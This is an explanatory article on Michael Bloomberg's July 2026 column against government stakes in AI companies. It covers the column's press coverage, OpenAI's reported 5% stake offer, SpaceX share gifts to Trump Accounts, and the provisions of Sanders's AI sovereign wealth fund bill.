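# Michael Bloomberg's July 2026 op-ed against government ownership of AI companies

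## What Bloomberg wrote and how it was reported

On July 20, 2026, Michael Bloomberg, the businessman and former mayor of New York City, published a column against giving the United States government shares in the country's largest artificial intelligence companies. These companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, build the models behind chatbots and similar products. Bloomberg wrote in response to two ideas and told readers to reject both. President Donald Trump had spoken favorably in June of the government taking a stake in such companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had introduced a bill that, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), would move 50% of the stock of any company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue into a public fund.

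The column runs to fewer than a thousand words and assumes that its readers already know how company ownership works.

### Shares, votes, IPOs and wealth funds

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and an equity stake is a holding of shares of any size. If a company has issued 1,000 shares, an investor with 50 of them owns 5% of it and receives 5% of any dividend, the part of the profit that the company pays to its owners. The investor also gains or loses as the share price moves. Owners of a young company that pays no dividends get cash only when they sell their shares.

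Many shares also carry votes. Holders of voting shares vote on major decisions such as mergers and elect the company's directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Companies can also issue shares without votes, so a government could own a tenth of an AI company's value and have no formal say in running it. Sanders wants voting shares, which his Senate office described in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* as a way for the public to help decide the future of the technology.

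An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a private company's shares to the general public. Until then, the company's owners are mostly founders, employees and professional investors. An IPO lets anyone with a brokerage account buy shares, as well as the pension funds and index funds that hold many households' savings. Fortune (2026) reported in June that several of the AI companies under discussion were preparing very large IPOs for later in the year.

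A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, which Prospect describes as a tool for managing a budget surplus or windfall, often from commodities. Norway's fund, the largest in the world, grew out of oil and gas revenue and now holds shares in more than 7,000 companies. Norway used money it already had to buy shares across many industries, which spread the risk, while Sanders's fund would start with shares from a single industry. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, cautioned that setting up such a fund would involve "many hard choices".

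### Bloomberg's interests in AI and in markets

Bloomberg, who is 84, co-founded the company now called Bloomberg LP in 1981 and ran it for most of the following four decades. He was mayor of New York from 2002 to 2013. He has been a Democrat, a Republican and an independent, and returned to the Democrats in 2018. In November 2019 he entered the Democratic presidential primaries, where Sanders was also a candidate, and he withdrew the following March. His campaign, which he paid for himself, took in more than $1.1 billion.

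Bloomberg's fortune depends on the financial markets. The main product of his company, Bloomberg LP, is the Terminal, a subscription service that traders and analysts use to get data, exchange messages and place trades. *Bloomberg's post-Mike moves are in motion* (Hoffman, 2026) put the price at $30,000 or more a year and the number of users at over 300,000. It also cited *Forbes* estimates that Bloomberg owns 88% of the company, that the company brings in $15 billion a year, and that he is worth $109 billion. Bloomberg LP also owns Bloomberg News, which has about 2,700 journalists, and Bloomberg Opinion, which published his column.

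Bloomberg LP both sells AI and buys it. In February 2026 it introduced a test version of ASKB, a conversational assistant for the Terminal. According to the announcement, carried in Markets Media's *Bloomberg Introduces Agentic AI to the Terminal* (2026), the company built ASKB on several language models, some commercial and others "open weight", meaning that their developers let anyone download and run them. As a buyer, Bloomberg LP has an interest in there being several suppliers.

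Bloomberg LP also invests in the AI industry through Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital firm that The Information described as "set up and solely backed by" the company. Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies. In 2026, according to the investor database entry F4's *Bloomberg Beta*, the firm took part in a $40 million funding round for Vals AI, which tests AI models, and a $63 million round for Skan AI. Bloomberg therefore has money in AI startups, and one of his main arguments is that government ownership would help the biggest AI companies shut startups out.

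Eight days after the column appeared, Hoffman reported that Bloomberg LP executives had talked informally with investment bankers about an IPO or some other transaction. Hoffman speculated that a minority stake in the company "might tempt everyone from AI labs to exchanges to asset managers", but reported no talks with an AI company. A spokesman said that Bloomberg had no plans to sell.

The author's note under the column identifies Bloomberg as founder and majority owner of Bloomberg LP and founder of Bloomberg Philanthropies, but it doesn't mention the AI assistant or the venture fund. Readers would want to know about these interests when a businessman writes about who should own an industry, although the interests don't make his arguments wrong. A customer of the AI companies, an investor in their smaller rivals and a possible seller of shares to them would also each want somewhat different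 things from Washington.

### The column and its argument

The column has circulated under two titles. The web address of the original contains the words "government-owned AI is a dangerous idea", while Bloomberg's own website carries the opening paragraphs under the title *Government-Owned AI Is a Terrible Idea*. Both adjectives come from the text, which opens with a "dangerous idea" gaining ground in Washington and later calls it a "terrible idea". *The Daily Item*, a Massachusetts newspaper, reprinted the whole column on July 22 with "terrible" in the title. The next day, Προκοπίου (2026) posted a Greek version on the Cypriot news site Philenews as *Γιατί η κρατική συμμετοχή στις εταιρείες ΑΙ είναι μια τρομακτική ιδέα*, or "Why state participation in AI companies is a frightening idea".

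Bloomberg wrote that the answer "isn't to take ownership of them". The Greek version changes the meaning, not just the style, by replacing "take ownership of" with "nationalize", a word Bloomberg does not use. Nationalizing a company means moving it, or a controlling part of it, from private owners to the state, so taking a small stake would not normally count.

The argument runs in seven steps.

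1. **The public already benefits from AI.** Trump had said that a government stake would let Americans share in AI's success. Bloomberg replies that they already do, as people who use chatbots, banks that look for fraud, doctors, farmers and owners of small businesses. He expects more to come through higher productivity, new companies and new jobs. As AI companies go public, their profits should spread further, and growth should bring in tax revenue for schools, job training and help for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

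2. **If the companies pay too little, change the tax code.** This takes two sentences. He does not say which tax he would change, or by how much.

3. **A government that owns shares corrupts its own regulation and breeds cronyism.** Companies come to succeed through political connections, lobbying budgets and electoral calculation instead of through better products. The more taxpayer money is at stake, the more reason they have to make politically safe decisions and avoid risks that might have paid off.

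4. **The biggest companies gain at the expense of startups.** Large firms with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" already bend the rules in their own favor. If the regulator is also a part owner, they will find it easier to block smaller rivals, and the results will be less innovation, less choice, lower wages and higher prices. For this reason he treats OpenAI's reported offer of a 5% stake to the government as "a red flag".

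5. **The public will pay for bailouts.** Once the companies have become "too big and bloated to fail", taxpayers will have to rescue them.

6. **The government could distort what AI systems tell people.** AI companies, he writes, are often "speech platforms". He mentions censorship and surveillance, but his main fear is that officials will shape the information that AI products give out, and he thinks the danger grows as the products become more capable.

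7. **Both parties should therefore reject the idea.** By this point the danger has grown from the economy to "our freedom and democracy".

Bloomberg's first two steps answer the case for public ownership. If Americans already share in the gains, and taxes can collect whatever is missing, the government doesn't need shares. In the next four, he argues that ownership would do harm, and these steps could hold even if the first two failed. Someone might believe that ordinary people have gained very little from AI and still think that a government stake would make matters worse. If the harms turned out to be small, the first two steps could still hold, but they would show only that a stake was unnecessary, which is a much weaker conclusion than "terrible".

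Much of the case therefore rests on how likely the harms are, and Bloomberg sounds more certain of them from one paragraph to the next. He first writes that the benefits of competition "can break down" when the government becomes a shareholder. In the next paragraph, he writes that politics "will corrupt regulatory decisions" and that bailouts will come "when", rather than if, the companies grow too big. He also writes that AI's downsides will be "infinitely greater" once the government is a part owner. Taken literally, that would outweigh any possible benefit of government ownership.

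He offers little evidence, which is normal in a newspaper column. His one historical example is America's "inefficient defense-industrial base". That industry consists largely of private contractors that sell to the government, so it is a better example of close ties between state and industry than of state shareholding. He also mentions that the federal government has recently become part owner of various technology companies, and calls all of those deals "misguided" without saying how any turned out.

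Bloomberg also does not say how large a stake would have to be to cause the harms he describes. OpenAI reportedly offered 5%, while Sanders's bill calls for half, with voting rights. Bloomberg applies the same list of harms to both and does not mention nonvoting shares. Some of his arguments depend on these details much more than others. Regulators might go easy on a company because the Treasury profits when its share price rises, and that incentive exists whether or not the shares carry votes. Changing what a chatbot says, however, requires some influence over the company's management. A nonvoting 5% stake would give the government much less influence than half the votes would, although it has other ways of applying pressure.

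### How news outlets reported it

*Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’* (Roytburg, 2026), the fullest news report, appeared in *Fortune* a day later. It accurately conveys Bloomberg's main arguments that Americans already benefit, that the tax code is the better tool, and that government shareholders would bring cronyism. But in several places, the report or the text published with it differs from what Bloomberg wrote.

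The plainest mistake is in a short summary that circulated with Roytburg's article, which says Bloomberg called current markets a "smoke-filled backroom". In the column, Bloomberg predicts that the market "becomes" one, instead of "a meritocracy", after the government becomes a shareholder. The summary turns his warning about public ownership into a complaint about private ownership, which would be closer to a reason for government to step in. The article itself correctly says that the market "will transform into" a backroom. The summary does have a thin basis in the column, since Bloomberg thinks big firms already have too much influence over the rules, but he plainly regards today's market as worth protecting.

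The headline has a similar problem. According to the headline, Trump's ownership plan would make George Orwell blush, but Bloomberg wrote, more narrowly, "The potential for propaganda would make George Orwell blush." That sentence comes from step six, which is about what AI systems tell people, not bailouts or startups. The body of the article is again accurate and connects Orwell to propaganda. The headline also leaves out the senator's bill, which was half of Bloomberg's target.

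Another departure, in the body of the article, changes the argument more. Roytburg writes that, in Bloomberg's view, a stake would turn Washington from a regulator into "an investor with incentives for profit". Bloomberg's complaint is nearly the opposite: "politics trump profits", meaning that a government shareholder would push companies to serve political ends at the expense of good business. He also worries that the government would be regulator and owner at once, whereas Roytburg's wording suggests it would stop being a regulator.

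Roytburg also made two smaller additions. The article refers to "the centrally planned economy on offer", but the column does not mention central planning apart from two jokes about Karl Marx. The article also says Bloomberg argued that Americans could simply buy shares once the companies go public. Bloomberg actually wrote that profits "will be diffused even more broadly", which leaves open who would hold the shares.

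Coverage abroad repeated some of these readings. Colliander's *Miljardären Bloomberg varnar för Trumps AI-planer* (2026), published on July 22 by the Swedish business site Realtid, links to the original column but follows *Fortune* closely, using the same three examples of AI's benefits: fraud detection, medical research and bookkeeping. It also describes the regulator as becoming a profit-driven investor, and it presents the centrally run economy as Bloomberg's own description of what is under consideration. It says that he calls the "emerging" market a smoky backroom, which leaves it unclear whether the backroom already exists, although a later paragraph describes the market as turning into one. A brief Chinese report from the same day, 中财网's *布隆伯格痛批特朗普AI政府持股计划或引发腐败* (2026), also describes the regulator as becoming an investor in pursuit of profit and uses the same three examples.

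All three reports end, or nearly end, with corruption, which Colliander calls Bloomberg's conclusion. But in the column, corruption is one of several harms, and the closing paragraphs are about political power and freedom. None of the reports mentions the bailouts or the argument that big companies would squeeze out startups. Colliander mentions OpenAI's 5% offer, but only as background, and does not say that Bloomberg saw it as a warning sign.

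Roytburg also wrote that while the populist left, the right and the AI companies had praised the idea, "one person isn't cheering". Several others had objected before Bloomberg did. Ma (2026) reported in early June that David Sacks, until recently Trump's adviser on AI, was warning against government stakes in the top AI companies. Two think tanks that favor free markets objected within days, the R Street Institute in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* and the Cato Institute (2026) in a critique of the Trump and Sanders ideas. Schrager (2026), *AI might be a great investment --- but not for the government*, called the plan "a terrible idea" in Bloomberg Opinion, which Bloomberg owns, about three weeks before his op-ed. Bloomberg's claim that Democrats and Republicans had offered "little criticism of their party comrades" is easier to defend than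 Roytburg's in *Fortune*, though Sacks is an exception to it.

### Replies

No one seems to have published a rebuttal to the column. But supporters of public ownership had already answered some of its points, and others did so the same week without mentioning Bloomberg.

On June 26, the People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, responded to the worry about political control by arguing that presidents do not need shares to push companies around. It pointed out that Trump had used regulatory power against private firms, and that he had shut down Anthropic's Fable model "with the flick of a pen" while the government owned none of the company. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks private ownership keeps politics out, but a weaker one to Bloomberg, who objects to the government being both regulator and shareholder. The examples show that the regulator's power is already large,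 but not how much a shareholder's vote would add to it.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who work at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, made a broader case for public equity in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, published in *The Nation* on July 24. They concede that AI may be a bubble and that, even at current prices, the dividends would probably come to only tens of billions of dollars a year, which is small next to the federal budget. They also accept that a government might use its shares to enrich the president's family, or that public ownership might deepen corruption. To address these risks, they propose that Congress supervise how the government votes its shares, alongside reform of campaign finance and the courts.

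For Wilkins and Tucker, the main reason to own shares is the votes, and the money is a minor one. Bloomberg's second step does not answer this argument, because a better tax code could raise as much revenue as a stake would but would not give the public a seat on OpenAI's board. His sixth step does apply to it. Wilkins and Tucker say that voters cannot now influence, for example, whether companies build their models to favor user engagement over accuracy, and they want public representatives on boards who could change such policies. Bloomberg fears much the same power, because officials who could order a chatbot to be more accurate could also order it to be more flattering to the government.

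## The stake the White House discussed with AI companies

In July 2026 the administration was in early talks with OpenAI about a stake in the company but did not yet have a plan, although the *Fortune* headline about Bloomberg's column referred to Trump's "AI ownership plan". The two sides had not settled who would hold the shares, whether the shares would carry votes, or how any money would reach the public. The idea had come from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who proposed it to Trump more than a year before Trump spoke about it to reporters.

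### Altman's pitch and the Public Wealth Fund

The Washington news site NOTUS first reported the talks in early June, in *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Two people familiar with the matter told NOTUS that Altman first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025 and had periodically discussed it with senior officials since, most recently in the weeks before the story. (The Next Web's later *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) dates the first pitch to early 2026, but the other reports agree on 2025.) The companies would give up the shares voluntarily, and the returns would go to some public purpose, perhaps a dividend for every household. Several of the people warned that the deal might never happen.

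According to Semafor, Altman had in mind a hybrid of the Alaska Permanent Fund and Trump Accounts. Alaska's fund invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend each year, but residents have no personal holding they can sell. Trump Accounts, created under a 2025 law, are investment accounts for children. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. The child owns the investments but generally can't withdraw them before the year they turn 18.

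In April 2026 OpenAI published a version of the idea in a policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which it presented as a set of ideas to start a conversation. One was a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. The passage that NOTUS quoted left open where the money would come from; policymakers and AI companies were to work out together how to "best seed the Fund". The fund could then buy "diversified, long-term assets" in AI companies and other businesses that use AI.

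A fund like that would resemble Norway's more than a block of OpenAI stock does. If OpenAI donated shares to it, the managers could sell some and buy into hundreds of other companies. The public would then lose less if OpenAI failed, and the government would have less reason to give OpenAI the special protection Bloomberg fears. The talks that followed were about the donation, and the reports on them contain little about diversifying afterwards.

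OpenAI also had a public relations reason to make the offer. NOTUS cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. In the first week of June, Altman presented the idea on Capitol Hill, where he met Sanders and leaders of both parties.

### What Trump said on June 5

On June 5, a reporter aboard Air Force One asked Trump whether he was considering government stakes in AI companies. Trump talked about the government's stake in the chipmaker Intel and how much money it had made, but did not say whether he wanted to do the same with AI. Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026) contains a full record of the exchange.

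Another reporter later asked Trump whether he had spoken to Altman. Trump replied that there were "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner of the companies. "We'll look into that", he added. He said he had spoken with all the companies and that a meeting with them was scheduled, probably for the following week. He also gave a political motive, saying that if Americans benefited from AI, "they're going to like it better".

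The words that Bloomberg quotes came after that. A reporter asked a partly inaudible question about "dividends for the American people". Trump answered "We'll see", likened the idea to making people partners in a revolution, and said it "would be a beautiful thing" and would make them rich.

Mike Bloomberg writes that the president "seems to like the concept", and presents "would be a beautiful thing" as Trump's opinion of the government becoming a part owner of AI companies. The quoted words are accurate, but the rest of the sentence is Bloomberg's. Trump was answering a question about dividends, and he called a partnership between the companies and the public beautiful. He talked about giving AI shares to the American public, and did not say that the government should keep them.

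Bloomberg's reading is still reasonable. The reporters had been asking about government stakes, and Trump had just boasted about one. Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, published the next day, made the same connection, though it changed "would" to "could". "Seems to like" is also a fair description of someone who said he would look into it. But Bloomberg's sentence omits that Trump's remarks fit two different arrangements. The government could own shares and pass on the income, or the shares could go to citizens. Under the second arrangement, the government would end up owning nothing, so most of Bloomberg's objections to it being a shareholder wouldn't apply.

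### The meeting and the companies

The companies learned about the meeting from Trump's remarks, according to three people quoted in NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. By the afternoon of Monday, June 8, the White House had not told them when or where it would take place. A day later, White House officials and people in the industry said no meeting had been scheduled, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026). One source thought Trump had probably talked to a single executive and exaggerated. A former White House aide thought the announcement was a deliberate opening move, and expected the meeting to happen because the executives would have to "play ball".

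That same week Trump promised to convene "the top 12 or 15 executives very shortly". But on June 17, *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reported that no meeting had yet emerged. The press accounts of OpenAI's offer in early July don't mention one either.

OpenAI is the only company that reporters have identified as offering shares. Trump claimed to have spoken with all of the companies about the idea, but a person close to Anthropic told NOTUS that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. Another told the Washington Examiner that Anthropic talked to the administration regularly but had not entered "any conversations around equity".

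Anthropic supported other ways of sharing the gains. Mueller reported that the company's June policy framework mentioned sovereign wealth funds and investment accounts for individuals. The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper, reported that the company was exploring a "digital dividend", or payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI industry. The government could make such payments without owning shares.

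Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coolly in June, according to Mueller. Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, declined to comment to NOTUS. Some people in the industry suspected that OpenAI wanted government backing in case it ran into financial trouble. "It's hard to fail when the government is attached to you", one told the Washington Examiner. These sources were anonymous, and some may have worked for OpenAI's competitors.

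### Children's accounts or a national fund

Mueller reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored putting the shares into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. They had not reached a decision by mid-June.

Under Lutnick's approach, the government would own the shares and have to decide how to vote them (if they carried votes), when to sell them and what to do with the proceeds. Alaska's fund, for example, has in recent years helped support the state budget as well as paying dividends, The Financial Express noted. Bessent's approach would move the shares into accounts that belong to children, leaving officials with far fewer decisions. It would also exclude all adults, including the workers most likely to lose a job to AI in the next few years.

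Both approaches needed more work. According to Mueller, the administration had dropped its plans for a general sovereign wealth fund in 2025 because of concerns about the national debt. The United States, unlike Norway, would have to borrow the money to invest. Donated shares would partly avoid the need to borrow. Trump Accounts invest in low-cost funds that track a broad US stock index (Brown, 2026, *Bessent compares Trump Accounts to the GI Bill*), so they had no obvious place for a block of OpenAI shares.

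In a third version, the government would pay for its shares. A column on the website of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, attributes this idea to Vice President JD Vance and calls it "relatively tame and vague". Buying would be expensive. The government put $8.9 billion into Intel for about a tenth of the company, and the same sum would buy about 1% of OpenAI at its March valuation.

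### The 5% offer and what it would be worth

In early July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its equity and hoped other leading American AI companies would put equal stakes into the same public fund. The Next Web, summarizing the report, listed Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants and noted that none had commented publicly. A month earlier, Axios had reported that the industry was discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. In Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a person familiar with the talks described them as very preliminary.

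Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, the figure given in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). That is roughly $125 of stock for each of the about 340 million people in the United States. If a fund paid out 5% of its value every year, each person would receive about $6 a year, and a family of four about $25.

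The table repeats the calculation for two larger cases. The first uses the $1 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for in its IPO, according to The Financial Express. The second adds a 5% stake in Anthropic at $900 billion, the valuation NOTUS gave in June.

| Companies giving 5% | Combined valuation | Value of the stake | Stock per American | Yearly payment at a 5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
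| OpenAI, March valuation | $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| OpenAI, reported IPO target | $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147 | $7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.75 trillion | $87.6 billion | $258 | $13 |

None of these payments would make anyone rich, although Trump said the partnership would. Supporters could reply that the stake would grow with the company. If OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the yearly payment would rise to about $63. But paying every American $1,000 a year from a 5% stake would require the participating companies to be worth a combined $136 trillion or so.

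If the whole $42.6 billion in shares went only to the nearly 70 million Trump Accounts that existed by October, each child would get about $600 in stock. That would add meaningfully to the government's $1,000, though most children don't qualify for that money because they were born before 2025.

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to win favor with the administration than a real benefit for the public. The payments would be small at the March valuation, which supports the criticism that the public wouldn't really benefit. Their size doesn't show whether OpenAI was trying to win favor, although $42.6 billion would be a lot for its shareholders to give up.

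### Unsettled questions of law, votes and dividends

If OpenAI donated the stake by creating new shares for the government, it would need to issue about 5.3 for every 100 that already existed, and every current owner's percentage would shrink by a twentieth. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of the company and legally controls it, would drop to 24.7%. Investors would also have to accept the loss or be outvoted. One of them, MGX, which co-led the March funding round, is backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants the American public to own a piece of OpenAI*. A foreign government therefore already had an indirect financial interest in OpenAI when the debate over US government ownership began.

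Such a gift might also not be fully voluntary. AI companies depend on the federal government for regulatory and logistical support, and NOTUS observed that refusing Trump's request could lead to a confrontation they would rather avoid. Shortly before the *Financial Times* report appeared, the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. Mueller speculated that the export controls the administration placed on Anthropic's models in June might become a step toward public equity, but there is no evidence that anyone in the administration offered to relax a restriction in return for shares.

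Axios and NBC Palm Springs both reported that the deal would likely require an act of Congress, while The Next Web treated the question as open. The Intel deal is not a clear precedent, because the administration carried it out under the CHIPS Act, which funds semiconductor manufacturing, and no equivalent law covers AI labs. Even if the Treasury could accept the shares as a gift, paying out the income as a dividend would need legislation, because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it.

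That legislation might have been hard to pass. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Mueller the proposal was a "head-scratcher." Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, raised concerns at a Senate hearing, where he compared his trust in the leaders of AI companies to his trust in a rest-stop bathroom.

The July reports also did not specify whether the government's shares would carry votes. With ordinary votes, a 5% holder could not outvote the OpenAI Foundation or replace the board by itself. But OpenAI might give the government's views more weight than those of other 5% holders because the government also regulates the company. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI might have to renegotiate the foundation's powers of control to accommodate the government as a shareholder.

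A more basic difficulty with the plan for paying the public is that AI companies tend to spend their money on growth instead of paying dividends. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, told Mueller that he did not expect dividends "in any normal sense for a very long time". Alaska doesn't have this problem, because oil revenue arrives as cash that the fund's managers can invest as they choose.

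A fund that held only OpenAI stock could still make payments by selling some of it. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year, it would have about 60% of its original shares after ten years. The fund would keep its value only if the share price rose by a little over 5% a year, and the payments would fall whenever the price did. The fund could also sell most of its OpenAI shares early and buy investments that pay dividends. The April paper seems to allow this, since it refers to diversified assets. The public would then get a steadier income but give up much of the growth that Altman wanted it to share.

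### What happened after July

No AI company appears to have agreed to give the federal government a stake by early December 2026. Reports of progress in the talks seem to stop in July, the month of Bloomberg's column. Anthropic completed its IPO in November without any reported transfer of shares to the government. The IPO raised about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). Donating shares is harder after an IPO because it would dilute thousands of outside shareholders.

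Something close to Bessent's version did go ahead, through private gifts. In September the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service issued temporary rules that let Trump Accounts receive donated stock. Musk promised in October to give every American child a share of SpaceX, and on November 25 he doubled the promise. *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) reported that the company will give one share to each active account and Musk will match it from his own holdings. The two shares were worth about $255 per child at the November 25 closing price. Estimates of the total range from nearly $18 billion to $18.35 billion. The higher figure comes from *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America* (Berkowitz, 2026), which counted every minor in the country instead of every account.

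The total could be much lower. Treasury opened most of the accounts automatically, parents still have to claim them, and SpaceX has not said whether an unclaimed account counts as active. Families had opened only about 8 million accounts themselves before automatic enrollment, according to Brown. If the gift reached only that many children, it would be worth about $2 billion. SpaceX plans to transfer its shares in December, and Musk plans to transfer his in June 2027. Families generally have to hold the shares for five years or until the child's account leaves its restricted period, whichever comes first.

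At full size, the gift would be about 1% of SpaceX, compared with the 5% that OpenAI offered. It would still be worth more than twice as much to each child as OpenAI's stake would be to each American, because SpaceX is a more valuable company and the gift goes only to children. Bessent said on November 20 that one of Anthropic's seven co-founders would also make a large gift to Trump Accounts soon, but did not name the person or the amount.

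These gifts avoid several obstacles that held up the government stake. The Treasury doesn't have to hold or vote the shares, and the donors didn't need an act of Congress to make their pledges. But the gifts give the public almost no control. Lin calculated that SpaceX's half of the gift will reduce existing owners' voting power by only about 0.1%, because Musk and other insiders hold shares with ten votes each. Musk will still control roughly 82% of the votes. This would do little to satisfy Wilkins and Tucker, who want public ownership mainly for the board seats.

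## Sanders's bill and how far Trump agreed with it

On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would give the public half the votes in every large AI company. Musk's gift of SpaceX shares, by contrast, will leave him in firm control of that company. Mike Bloomberg urges readers to reject Sanders's plan and Trump's idea for the same reasons, although the bill would take ten times the percentage that OpenAI offered and would be compulsory.

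### Why Sanders wants half

Sanders first set out the plan in a June 1 *New York Times* op-ed, which his Senate office republished. He argued that AI companies had built their models on books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without asking or paying them. He wrote that this work "has essentially been stolen" and that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth".

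Sanders compares AI to the oil that paid for Norway's and Alaska's funds. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, whose objections appear in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, replies that those governments already owned or controlled the resource. This is a fair criticism, because the US government never owned the novels and code that the companies used. If the companies did steal them, the writers and programmers have the first claim, but the bill sets aside nothing specifically for them.

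Sanders's other reason for the bill is control, which doesn't depend on who owned the training data. He objects to a few billionaires deciding how AI develops, and he said in his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans must have "the ability to slow it down". According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, he told reporters that the people voting the public's shares could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses.

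The bill's opening findings cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund, which overstates their support. OpenAI and Anthropic had both proposed some kind of fund, but neither had endorsed a compulsory transfer of half its stock. The Musk quotation is about federal checks for people who lose work to AI, and the government could send those checks without owning shares.

### Which companies would owe the tax

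Under the Senate text, a company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50% of the total. A company with 1,000 shares would issue 1,000 more. An investor with 100 of the original shares would keep them, but their stake would fall from 10% to 5%. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, points out that the bill would override company bylaws and the board or shareholder votes that new shares usually require.

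The Treasury would receive the same mix of shares as existing owners hold. If a founder held special stock with ten votes a share, the company would have to issue an equal amount of that stock to the government, so the founder could not keep control by giving up only ordinary shares.

Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also contains a continuing charge. Whenever a company issued more shares, even to pay employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. Suppose a company worth $800 billion, half owned by the fund, sold $100 billion of new shares to investors. The company would then be worth $900 billion, and the fund's half would rise from $400 billion to $450 billion, although the government had paid nothing. The other existing owners would lose that $50 billion. AI companies raise a great deal of money by selling shares, so this charge could matter to them nearly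 as much as the first transfer.

The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Each would owe half of its stock, whether or not it made a profit. Receipts only determine which companies owe the tax, although Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) describes the plan as taxing gross receipts.

The $200 million threshold is low for a measure aimed at "the largest" AI companies. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is about 235 times the threshold. A startup whose AI sales grew from $199 million to $201 million would owe half its stock.

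The definition of an AI business is also broad. It covers:

- AI data centers;
- the chips, computers and networking equipment that go into them;
- the development, distribution or sale of models above a certain size, which the bill measures by the amount of computing used in training;
- advanced robotics.

Chipmakers and robot manufacturers would therefore owe the tax along with OpenAI. The bill doesn't define "distribution", so a company that builds products on other firms' models might also have to pay. Bloomberg LP does this with its ASKB assistant, but it could owe the tax only if its AI receipts passed $200 million.

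Companies with both AI and other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. Google, for example, would have to split its Gemini models and AI data centers from YouTube. The separated AI company could not lend to other businesses, own shares in them, share directors with them or enter joint ventures with them. A company in another line of business also could not "hold" the AI company. The bill doesn't define "hold", and a literal reading could force out banks and other ordinary investors. Sanders had conceded in his op-ed that a government stake is "complicated" when AI is only part of a company's business.

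To find companies that owed the tax, the Internal Revenue Service would require large customers to report what they bought and from whom. Sanders's section-by-section summary puts the reporting threshold at $25 million in purchases. A company that failed to file a return would owe $1 million, a trivial sum for a business of this size. Underpayment would bring a more serious penalty, raising the government's share from 50% to 60%.

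### Who would vote the public's shares

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI, inside the Treasury Department, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members for five-year terms and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members could not own AI stock, have worked for an AI company in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years after leaving the commission.

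Sanders's office describes the nominees as coming from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress", but under the bill, leaders of the majority party would draw up the lists. The Senate majority leader would do so for the chair and the members representing labor, AI expertise and public safety. The speaker of the House would do so for the vice-chair and the members with expertise in managing large funds and in privacy. Senior members of the minority party would have no right to be consulted on the chair or vice-chair, but would have that right for the other five seats.

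If the bill had become law in June 2026, Republicans would have written every list of candidates and Trump would have chosen from them. The limit of four members per party would have kept three seats for non-Republicans, but Republicans would have picked them too. Sanders presents the commission as a way to take AI away from a few powerful people, but its first members would have owed their jobs to Trump.

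The commission would have more power than Sanders promised in his op-ed, where he called for equal representation on each company's board. The bill requires the commission to elect as many of its own representatives to the board as its votes allow. Half the votes is enough to block anything that needs a majority, and usually enough to win director elections, because some of the other shareholders don't vote. At a company with thousands of investors, the commission could probably fill the whole board.

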